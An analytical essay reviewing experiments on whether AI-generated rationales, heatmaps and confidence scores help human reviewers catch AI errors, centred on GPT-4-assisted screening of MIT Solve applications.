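Even the bare recommendation gave a very short reason, because it told the screener which criteria the application had failed (for example, "Fails criterion 2"). The narrative condition added about 200 words on each criterion, or roughly 1,000 words for all five. Most people would need about four minutes to read that much, but the timer allowed two and a half minutes for the rationales and the application together.

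An early abstract for a seminar at UMass calls the narrative condition "explainable AI". The later name is better. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the text is a rationale for the verdict and that the AI isn't really explaining itself.

### More agreement and more rejections

| | No advice | Bare recommendation | Narrative rationale |
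|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4's verdict was "pass" | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4's verdict was "fail" | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Applications that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The unaided screeners never saw GPT-4's verdicts, so their 54% agreement with them comes from shared judgment and chance. Chance could account for most of it, because if a screener passes 68% of applications at random and GPT-4 passes 40% (its pass rate across the decisions in that condition), the two will agree 46% of the time. The unaided screeners and GPT-4 often differed on which applications should advance.

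Without this baseline, readers could easily overstate how much evaluators relied on the advice. Evaluators' decisions matched the AI's recommendations 67% of the time on average across all three conditions, including one in which evaluators saw no recommendations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post from a technology consultancy, reports this figure as the rate at which evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations.

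Screeners agreed with the AI about equally often whether or not its advice came with a narrative, but the pass rate differed more. After adjusting for which applications each person saw, Lane and colleagues estimate that advice without a narrative lowered the pass rate by 6.8 percentage points and advice with one lowered it by 11.5. The tool was partly meant to lower the pass rate, because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries and unaided screeners rejected only about a third.

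The researchers report that the two effects differ significantly, but they cite a test of whether the three conditions differ at all, F(2, 2999) = 14.5. Based on their standard errors, the gap between narrative and bare is a little over two standard errors, or about one and a half after also adjusting for how lenient each screener was. Those standard errors are about the size they would be if all 3,002 decisions were independent, but the decisions came from 228 people judging the same 48 applications. The overall gap may well be real, but the evidence for it is not strong, though it is better for one kind of application.

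### Failing for quality and failing for lack of a prototype

The researchers divided the 48 applications by GPT-4's verdict and, for the failures, by whether the failed criterion was objective or subjective.

| GPT-4's verdict | Applications | Rejected with no advice | Rejected with bare recommendation | Rejected with narrative rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 22.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
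| Fail on an objective criterion | 11 | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 17 | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

When GPT-4 recommended a pass, both forms of advice cut rejections by 10.4 points. When it failed an application on an objective criterion, bare advice raised rejections by 22.9 points and narratives raised them by 19.6, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.689). The narrative made a detectable difference only when GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion, where bare advice raised rejections by 20.3 points and narratives raised them by 31.8 (p = 0.006).

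A likely reason is that the bare recommendation already named the criterion. A screener who reads "Fails criterion 2" knows to look for a prototype, and 200 more words on the missing prototype don't add much. "Fails criterion 5" means only that the application isn't good enough, so the screener first learns what is supposed to be wrong with it from the narrative. This fits the interviews, in which screeners tended to give applications the benefit of the doubt when they had no clear reason to reject them. A narrative provides a reason, though not necessarily a good one.

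The screeners seem to have adopted GPT-4's type of reason as well as its verdict. Screeners who rejected an application had to record which criterion it failed. GPT-4 and the screener both failed an application on subjective grounds in 4% of decisions without advice, 11% with bare advice and 15% with narratives. The share of decisions in which GPT-4 failed an application on subjective grounds but the screener rejected it on objective grounds was 4% in every condition. If the narratives had mainly prompted screeners to read more closely, they might also have found a few more objective faults.

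However, the subjective result rests on 17 applications and the objective one on only 11, so a few unusually persuasive rationales could have a large effect on either figure. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the type of criterion from the effect of how much screeners already agreed with GPT-4. Unaided screeners rejected 59% of the applications that GPT-4 failed on objective grounds and only 24% of those it failed on subjective grounds, so there was more room for a rationale to change minds about the subjective failures.

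### Experts followed the narratives too

Of the 228 participants, 156 (68%) were students or recent graduates. The experts each screened more applications on average, so they made about 42% of the decisions. Press coverage of the 2026 version of the paper, by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* and by Okoone, incorrectly describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators.

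This correction would matter a great deal if only the students had been susceptible to the rationales. Lane and colleagues tested for that and found no significant difference in how advice affected the overall pass rates of experts and community screeners. The estimates for each type of verdict are more informative:

| Change in agreement with GPT-4, compared with no advice | Experts, bare | Experts, narrative | Community, bare | Community, narrative |
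|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdict was "pass" | +7.4 points | +2.9 | +13.5 | +16.4 |
| Fail on an objective criterion | +19.1 | +16.2 | +23.1 | +25.0 |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | +12.3 | +26.6 | +23.4 | +34.4 |

For subjective failures, experts responded less than community screeners to both forms of advice, though neither difference is statistically significant. But adding the rationale raised experts' agreement by 14.3 points, compared with 11.0 for community screeners, which doesn't suggest that experts discounted the rationales. The standard errors on the differences between the groups are about 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect of expertise.

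The exception is applications that GPT-4 passed. Narratives made community screeners 16.4 points more likely to pass them, while the experts' rate rose by a statistically insignificant 2.9 points. The 13.5-point difference between these effects is significant at the 1% level. The abstract omits this difference and describes the effects as consistent across experts and non-experts.

Part of the explanation may be that the experts' pass rate had less room to rise, since without advice they already passed about 83% of these applications, compared with about 74% for the community screeners. That can't be the whole explanation, because bare advice raised the experts' rate by 7.4 points. The researchers also tested eight such interactions, and even if none were real, there would be roughly an 8% chance that at least one would be significant at the 1% level. Confirming the exception would take another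 experiment.

Léonard Boussioux, another of the researchers, describes the experts more favourably in *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an interview with his university's Foster School of Business. He says they scrutinised the suggestions more critically, looking for evidence for or against them, and that this usually led them to agree with the AI. It is better to agree after scrutiny than without it, but the final decisions look the same. DHInsights reports a study of skin conditions in which domain expertise seemed to help more, as trained clinicians resisted persuasive AI explanations better than lay people did.

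### What the mouse clicks can show

The researchers logged mouse clicks for every group except the staff, which gave them 1,959 decisions to analyse. They took clicks as a sign of engagement with the application. Based on the results, they propose a skill called "AI interaction expertise", the ability to interpret and question AI output, which they distinguish from domain expertise.

People who clicked more passed fewer applications. The coefficient is −0.203 per unit of the natural logarithm of clicks. Since the model is linear, doubling the clicks is associated with a fall of about 14 percentage points in the chance of a pass (0.203 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14). The paper's text reports an 18% fall in the odds, which treats the coefficient as a change in log odds. That would be correct for a logistic model but not for this one.

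A more important problem concerns the abstract's claim that deeper engagement with objective failures led people to override GPT-4 more often, especially with narratives. For these applications, the slope on clicks is −0.394 without advice. The analysis adds 0.174 to the slope for bare advice and 0.285 for narratives, which gives:

$$-0.394 + 0.174 = -0.220 \qquad\qquad -0.394 + 0.285 = -0.109$$

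Both slopes are still negative. Among people given narratives, those who clicked more passed slightly fewer applications, and so overrode GPT-4's "fail" slightly less often. The positive 0.285 means that clicking was less strongly associated with rejecting among people given narratives than among people given no advice, so the advice raised rejections most among people who clicked little. A simple explanation is that people who explore an application see for themselves that it has no prototype, so they learn less from GPT-4's verdict.

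For subjective failures, the slopes are −0.100 without advice, −0.311 with bare advice and −0.224 with narratives. Only the slope for bare advice differs statistically significantly from the slope without advice. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners with bare advice had to search the application to work out what GPT-4 objected to, while screeners with narratives could rely on the text. That fits the idea that narratives replace checking, but the data can't establish it, because the experiment didn't assign screeners to click more or less. They may have clicked more on applications they already doubted. Screeners also had to select the failed criterion when they rejected an application. If the click count includes that selection, it creates some of the link between clicking and rejecting.

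### Whether the decisions got better

Agreement and rejection rates don't show whether screeners chose well. For that, the researchers needed another opinion of the applications. MIT Solve's judges rated them on four scales, with each judge scoring six of the 48. If screening works, the applications that screeners passed should have higher average scores than those they rejected. The table gives that difference, calculated from the coefficients in the working paper:

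| Judges' scale | No advice | Bare recommendation | Narrative rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both forms of advice improved selection on all four scales compared with unaided screening. The improvement was significant on all four scales for bare recommendations and on three for narratives, which came out slightly ahead on feasibility. Lane and colleagues write that screeners with bare recommendations outperformed both other groups, but they did not test the two forms against each other on quality. The largest difference between the forms is 0.065 points, and the standard errors of the estimated improvements are about 0.05. The results are therefore good evidence that advice helped, but almost no evidence that one form helped more than the other.

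Screeners could have improved their selections just by agreeing with GPT-4 more often, so better selections don't prove better judgment. The analysis doesn't include how well GPT-4 would have done alone, so it can't show whether the screeners added anything.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later conference version, is closer to those figures. It reports that both forms of advice beat unaided screening, and that narratives did no better than bare recommendations, even though people followed them more often. The abstract adds that narratives may have led people to reject more unconventional applications with high potential. Boussioux likewise told the Foster School of Business that AI assistance improved outcomes with or without explanations.

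By 2026 the conclusion had become less favourable to narratives. Wright quotes the new version as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". According to Okoone, this version compares each decision with the view of four human experts and classifies it as correct, a false positive or a false negative. Narratives reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. Neither article gives the number of false positives or false negatives.

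| Version | Measure of quality | Bare advice against none | Narrative against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2024–25 | Judges' average scores | Better | Better on most scales, though the text stresses bare advice |
| Conference abstract, 2025 | Expert evaluations | Better | Better |
| 2026 version | Correct or incorrect by a four-expert benchmark | Better | No improvement |

The change of measure could explain the different conclusions, because an average score reflects how serious each error is, which an error count ignores. Suppose that narratives lead screeners to reject six more weak applications and six more strong ones. The number of errors stays the same, so there is no improvement by the four-expert benchmark. But if the six weak applications were terrible and the six strong ones were only just good enough, the average score of the passed applications would rise relative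 to that of the rejected ones.

Both measures depend on people's opinions. A "false negative" here is an application that the screener rejected and the experts liked, but the experts could be wrong. None of these versions reports whether the ventures went on to improve anyone's health. It is also unclear how the benchmark relates to the earlier ratings. At six applications per judge, rating all 48 would take at least eight judges, so the four experts must be a new panel unless Okoone means four ratings for each application.

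### Fewer overrides of GPT-4's mistaken rejections

The most serious criticism of the narratives is that they made people less likely to correct GPT-4's mistakes. Wright quotes the 2026 version as saying that narratives "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Ayoubi told ESSEC Knowledge that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a good application, screeners overrode it 80% of the time with bare advice and 40% of the time with narratives.

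That is a huge effect, and much larger than anything in the working paper. There, over all 28 applications that GPT-4 failed, screeners overrode it 40% of the time with bare advice and 35% with narratives. A fall of 40 points on the good applications and of 5 points overall are compatible if the good ones were a small part of the total. If narratives made no difference to the other applications, the good ones would have to be about one in eight of the 28:

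$$\frac{5}{40} \times 28 = 3.5$$

So Ayoubi's figures may describe three or four applications. With about 21 screeners per application in each condition, that would be 60 to 90 decisions with bare advice and about as many with narratives. A drop from 80% to 40% in samples of that size is too large to dismiss as random variation between screeners. But it would depend on three or four rationales, which are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 writes one that leads screeners to reject a good application.

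If the figures hold up, they show how well screeners could tell GPT-4's wrong rejections from its right ones, which the overall following rates can't show. With bare advice, screeners would have overridden GPT-4 on 80% of the good applications it failed and on about a third of the others it failed, so they would have been quite good at telling the two apart. With narratives, they would have overridden it on 40% of the good applications and still about a third of the others, which leaves very little discrimination. The narratives would have made screeners more likely to accept GPT-4's rejections when those rejections were wrong.

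The loss seems to be greatest for advice to reject. But APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, an excerpt from a Computerworld report, notes that evaluators also went along with the AI when it approved ideas that the experts considered sub-par. This fits the earlier figures, in which both forms of advice raised agreement with "pass" verdicts by about 10 points.

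Wright sums up the mechanism by saying that people stop checking. The working paper gives this some indirect support. Screeners spent almost exactly as long on each decision in all three conditions, with estimated differences of 2 seconds or less. People with narratives had up to 1,000 more words in front of them, so any time they spent reading the rationales most likely came out of their time on the application. But the countdown would have kept the times similar in any case, and people could have skipped the rationales. The best evidence would be a record of how long each person spent on each part of the screen. The researchers collected times for specific parts of the application page, but the working paper's analysis uses only total decision times and clicks.

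Two and a half minutes per application may be too short for a fair test of explanations. Readers are meant to compare a rationale with the case, and these screeners hardly had time to read both. With ten minutes and a bonus for accuracy, they might have used the same text to catch GPT-4's mistakes. But MIT Solve uses AI at this stage because it has too many applications for the time available, and an organisation that could spend ten minutes on each would have less need of the tool.

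### A more accurate adviser

The experiment used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, and later models are probably better at this kind of task. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a forecasting contest on 30 technology ventures that launched on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, after the models' training data ended. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of which ventures would raise more money had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results. The correlations for the human forecasters, 346 managers and three trained investors, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combined human and AI predictions were less accurate than the AI's alone.

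Unlike the MIT Solve experiment, the contest had a real outcome to predict. But an AI that predicts fundraising on Kickstarter well may not be good at judging which proposals deserve a health grant.

If an adviser really is that much better than the people it advises, a narrative that made screeners follow all of its advice more often would improve their decisions. But in Ayoubi's figures, the drop in overrides was concentrated in cases where GPT-4 was wrong, which is more harmful than a general rise in compliance. A newer model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but its reasons for them might also be more persuasive, and an experiment with GPT-4 can't show which change would matter more.

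## Whether written reasons help people tell right advice from wrong

Ayoubi's figures from MIT Solve suggest that narratives made screeners worse at spotting GPT-4's mistakes, but those figures may cover only three or four applications. Most other experiments on AI advice use cases with known right answers, so researchers can check whether reasons widen the gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice, or just raise both rates.

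### The average effect on accuracy

Most summaries of this research pool accuracy results, which cannot distinguish these two possibilities. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites two meta-analyses. Schemmer and others (2022) found no extra benefit from explanations over a prediction alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

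That standard is demanding, because advice can help a person who still performs worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' result raises the question of what the person contributes, but it doesn't show whether written reasons would help the person contribute more.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a newer pooled analysis that includes some data from 2019 and 2021, covers 16 versions of explained advice and 1,423 people. It mainly compares explained advice with a method that collects human and AI judgments independently and then combines them. That method was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In the one dataset with expert dermatologists, explained advice did no better than unexplained advice.

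Fok and Weld note that in earlier experiments where explanations did raise accuracy, they may simply have convinced people to trust the AI blindly.

### Making the reasons more persuasive

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the reasons were. They recruited 320 people through Prolific. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold, from facts such as age and education. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67–69% of the time for students and 72–76% of the time for incomes.

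A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it. Each participant made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was right, so those who saw explanations had some chance to learn how much to trust them.

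Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of advice (p = 0.44), though the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. They had also predicted that people would follow the AI more often, which did not hold up well either. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the increase for persuasive explanations was only marginally significant, and the rate tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The exaggerated and manipulative language in those explanations may have put people off.

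If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and its wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by only 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that rise, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about how well people tell right advice from wrong.

It is more informative to look separately at how often people followed right and wrong predictions. People who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase was as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, or larger in some conditions. This suggests that the explanations made people somewhat worse at telling the two apart. However, Marusich and colleagues present these rates in a graph and call the analysis exploratory, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a firm result. In another exploratory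 comparison, about 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive styles. That difference points the same way but was not significant.

Explanations had little chance to help in this task. GPT-4o's prompt contained the same facts about the student that participants saw in a table, so the explanation could only draw attention to those facts or interpret them. Participants also could not check whether 5–10 hours of weekly study was enough to pass. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that accuracy barely changed with explanations (49.8% before, 48.8% after), though people became more confident.

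### What a slope of −0.88 means

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people living in Germany or Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. They had some experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Three automotive experts decided the right answer for each listing. The AI, GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right 75% of the time.

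Some participants also saw the verdicts that GPT-5.1 reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some got written explanations, and some got both additions:

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
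| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, rose by 5.1 percentage points from the first row to the last. To see where this gain came from, they plotted each condition on a graph, with the following rate for right advice on the horizontal axis and the override rate for wrong advice on the vertical axis. Between the first condition and the last, the following rate rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the override rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The slope is:

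$$\frac{35.4-43.8}{77.4-67.8}=\frac{-8.4}{9.6}\approx-0.88$$

Suppose people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. For each one-point rise in the share of right advice they followed, the share of wrong advice they overrode would fall by one point, giving a slope of −1.

Accuracy could still rise, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. A one-point rise in how often people followed right advice would offset a three-point fall in how often they overrode wrong advice.

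The observed slope of −0.88 is well above −3, so participants became more accurate. But it is close to −1, so they improved almost entirely by agreeing with the advice more often. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew only from 11.6 points to 12.8. If the extra information had helped people catch errors, they would have overridden wrong advice more often, and the slope would have been positive.

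The slope is less precise than it looks because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, giving 240 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. The 8.4-point fall in overrides therefore has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if every decision was independent. The true gap could have grown by several points more than observed, or it could have shrunk. The result is a good reason not to credit the explanations with helping people tell right advice from wrong, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect on that ability.

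Participants in every condition would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's verdicts, which were right 75% of the time. Over the whole experiment, they overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%. When people override an adviser this badly, almost anything that makes them accept its advice more often will improve their accuracy.

When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them separately made people more likely to follow the overall verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the two verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was useless as evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of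 the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement may also have looked more like independent confirmation than it was, since both verdicts came from the same model.

### Advice with no single right answer

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 employees in South Korea a hypothetical pension balance to divide among eleven investment products. Each participant chose a portfolio, saw one recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choice. Half saw a GPT-4 Turbo recommendation that put more money in risky products, and half saw a safer one from GPT-4o. Some participants in each half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

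The researchers asked each model for a portfolio 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o gave 16 times. Participants didn't know which model had made the recommendation. The experiment therefore compares an aggressive portfolio with a conservative one and can't show whether people find one model more persuasive than the other.

Choi and colleagues measured "pass-through" rather than a following rate. They scored each participant's final portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The average scores of the two groups would have differed by 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation they saw, and by about 0 if everyone had ignored it. The difference was 0.37 after the researchers adjusted for participants' first choices.

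Pass-through was 0.32 without a rationale and 0.41 with one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179), but based on the standard errors, the true effect of a rationale could be anywhere between about −0.04 and +0.22. The experiment could therefore have missed quite a large effect, since an increase of 0.22 would raise pass-through by about two thirds.

It is harder to say whether more pass-through would be good. A cautious person may be right to choose the safer portfolio, and someone with other savings may be right to take more risk. Nobody can sort the recommendations into right and wrong, so the experiment can measure how far people follow advice, but not over-reliance, under-reliance or how well people tell right advice from wrong.

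The Sharpe ratio, which measures the return above a risk-free rate per unit of risk, is an obvious substitute for a right answer. The aggressive recommendation had a slightly lower ratio than the conservative one, but participants' final portfolios did not differ detectably on this measure. Even the ranking of the recommendations depends on the researchers' assumption that the returns on the eleven products were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.2 between them would reverse the ranking.

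The study asked participants how their original portfolio compared with the recommendation on expected return and risk, a question whose right answer the researchers could calculate. About 27% of participants thought their own portfolio was better on both, but only 3% had one that was. Those who made this mistake revised their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. They answered the question after making their decision, so some may have been justifying a choice to ignore the advice. One way to test whether reasons improve judgment in a task like this would be to compare how often people make this mistake with and without a rationale.

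Screening has some of the same difficulty when the right answer is defined as the opinion of other experts, as it was at MIT Solve. A rationale that leads reviewers to agree more with those experts may improve their judgment or just pass on the experts' tastes.

### Overrides that are no more accurate

Reasons can also make people follow the AI less. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022), participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They saw an AI recommendation with highlighted keywords. Some explanations highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

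*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. They reasonably suspected gender bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made when the explanation highlighted words about the job.

This may be because the AI can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it labels a man "professor" partly because of the word "he", he may still be a professor, and participants couldn't tell from the highlighting which suspicious verdicts were wrong.

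According to Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), explanations that seemed relevant to the task led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypical errors. For example, if the word "schools" is highlighted, a reader might see no reason to suspect bias and accept the AI's prediction that a woman is a teacher, when she is a professor who studies schools.

An organisation that treats overrides as a sign of careful oversight could add explanations, see its reviewers reject more of the AI's verdicts, and conclude that they had become more vigilant. But if the extra overrides are no more accurate than the earlier ones, and the AI is usually right, the explanations have probably made the organisation's decisions worse.

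*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which explanations about fairness helped participants correctly deny parole to people who went on to reoffend. However, the explanations had a negligible effect on overall accuracy and no significant effect on participants' bias towards accepting the AI's output.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

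The best evidence that explanations can expose errors comes from a factory study. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI had detected a possible defect.

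Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the AI's right verdicts, compared with 93.5% for workers with only the score. They also overruled 96.9% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4%. Both differences were statistically significant. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

The evidence on wrong verdicts is limited because the AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes on the 200 images (two missed defects and three false alarms). Based on the override rates, workers without heatmaps accepted about 15 of 110 wrong verdicts, while those with heatmaps accepted about 4 of 130. The two groups clearly differed, but a different five mistakes might have been harder to see on a heatmap.

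The same researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved the main measure of performance, balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with lesions and the accuracy on images without them. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI's right verdicts more often (82.1% compared with 72.4%) but overruled its wrong verdicts less often (50.8% compared with 57.7%).

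Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement in performance to experts following more right advice and overruling more wrong advice, which is true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists. The radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without heatmaps, so their whole improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. Without heatmaps, they reported lesions on roughly a third of the healthy X-rays, while the AI raised only three false alarms in 43, so they could improve a lot by agreeing with it more often.

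The table compares these results with those for used cars and those from the loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues. Each cell gives the rate without the explanation, then the rate with it. For loans, the rates for right advice without explanations and with feature weights are calculated from the overall accuracy.

| Task and explanation | AI accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points |
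|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, written explanations | 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 9.9 → 12.3 |
| Loans, feature weights | 67% | 79.8% → 81.6% | 62.0% → 62.5% | 17.8 → 19.1 |
| Loans, expected profits | 67% | 79.8% → 83.8% | 62.0% → 70.9% | 17.8 → 12.9 |
| Chest X-rays, heatmaps | 90% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% | 30.1 → 32.9 |
| Circuit boards, heatmaps | 97.5% | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% | 79.9 → 95.5 |

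The factory is the only setting in the table where people followed wrong advice less often with explanations than without them. Showing expected profits seems to have done the most harm, though that pilot study was small and the increase in over-reliance was not significant (p = 0.14). The increase came mostly from recommendations to refuse a loan, where participants saw a predicted loss. In the other three rows, the gap hardly changed.

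### What the factory had that the other tasks lacked

A heatmap on a circuit board shows the worker where to look, and the picture of a faultless board shows what should be there. If the AI has mistaken dust for a defect, the worker can see the dust. The explanation resembles the path through the maze in Fok and Weld's argument because it lets the worker quickly check one area instead of searching the whole image.

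On an X-ray, the heatmap also shows the radiologist where to look, but it doesn't help them decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which may be harder than finding it. The radiologist has no image of the same lungs in perfect health for comparison.

The factory workers were also very good at recognising defects. They had an average of almost 14 years of experience, knew the products, and overruled 86.4% of wrong verdicts even without heatmaps. The heatmaps only had to direct their attention, because the workers already knew enough to use them. But experience alone can't explain the difference between them and the radiologists, who had been in their jobs for about as long.

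Explanations can also raise accuracy when people are very bad at a task, because such people lose little by relying less on their own judgment and following the AI more closely. *Beyond AI advice* reports that in Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people without AI help were right only 51.1% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that even random highlighting raised accuracy in that experiment. A large gain in accuracy there may therefore involve no improvement in people's ability to catch the AI's errors.

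These comparisons are suggestive, but the factory and X-ray experiments differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. The factory experiment took place on site and used a more accurate AI, while the X-ray experiment took place online. A better test would keep the workers and the images the same and vary how easy the AI's mistakes are to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this when they coloured the faulty paths in their mazes.

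Heatmaps also differ from written reasons because they mark a place without giving an argument for a conclusion. A sentence such as "the capacitor at the top left is missing" might work as well as a heatmap for someone inspecting a circuit board, since they could check it at a glance. But a screener who reads 200 words on why a venture isn't innovative enough has far more to check. An experiment could give the same reviewers a short pointer to a passage in some applications and a full argument in others, which could show whether the pointer alone is enough to make them catch more mistakes.

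## Probabilities and confidence scores as advice

A percentage gives the reader no reasoning to check, but it can show which verdicts are less certain. If a system prints "95%" beside one verdict and "60%" beside the next, the reviewer knows to check the second more closely, whereas two "Fail" verdicts without percentages look the same. This helps only if the percentages tend to be higher when the system is right, and if readers can combine them with what they already know. Experiments have found problems with both conditions.

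### Three percentages that look alike

A reviewer might see the probability of an outcome ("22% likely to meet the criteria"), the system's confidence in its verdict ("78% confident"), or the system's measured accuracy ("right on 75% of past proposals"). The accuracy figure describes the system's record, so it is the same for every proposal.

The probability of the outcome and the confidence in the verdict are easy to convert into each other if the system fails everything below 50%. A 22% chance of meeting the criteria is a 78% chance that "Fail" is right. With any other cutoff, the verdict can contradict the more likely outcome. At MIT Solve, where the cutoff was 75%, a GPT-4 score of 70% on a criterion produced a "fail" even though that score meant the application probably met the criterion.

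An AI's measured accuracy depends on the cases used to test it. For example, in one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen, Lu Feng, Ayala Bloch and Sarit Kraus, 27 students solved visual puzzles with help from an AI. The students were told on screen that its past accuracy was about 76%. That figure combined the results of DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles, which was right on 87.9% of a standard test set, and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was right on 10 of 16 puzzles.

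A more useful figure is hidden in the results. The researchers analysed 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's, and their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of them, or 52%. The AI probably did worse here than its headline figure because people and AI tend to agree on the easy puzzles. But a reader only has to choose between the AI's answer and their own when the two differ, so 52% is the number they need. (Switching was still the better bet, since the students' first answers were right about 37% of the time.)

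### How to test a stated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it marks "80%" are right, and the same holds for every other percentage. DCNet produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do. The formula doesn't ensure that answers marked 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Engineers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on cases with known answers. Cohen and colleagues didn't apply such a correction, and they warn readers not to treat DCNet's numbers as calibrated.

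A percentage written by a language model may be even less like a measurement, because the model predicts "90%" in the same way as any other text. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each answer to a logic question. It often gave very high numbers for wrong answers.

Anyone can test such numbers without access to the model's internals. They need a set of cases with known answers, and then they group the verdicts by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Here are invented results for the foundation's 200 proposals:

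| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 120 | 98 | 82% |

The system's average stated confidence is 86%, but it is right 75% of the time. Most of this overconfidence comes from the verdicts marked 95%. The 60% row shows very little, because 11 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between about a third and three quarters.

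These numbers are overconfident but still useful, because verdicts with higher stated confidence are correct more often. The foundation could show reviewers "82%" in place of "95%". A system that printed "75%" beside every verdict would be perfectly calibrated on these proposals but would not help reviewers find the 50 errors.

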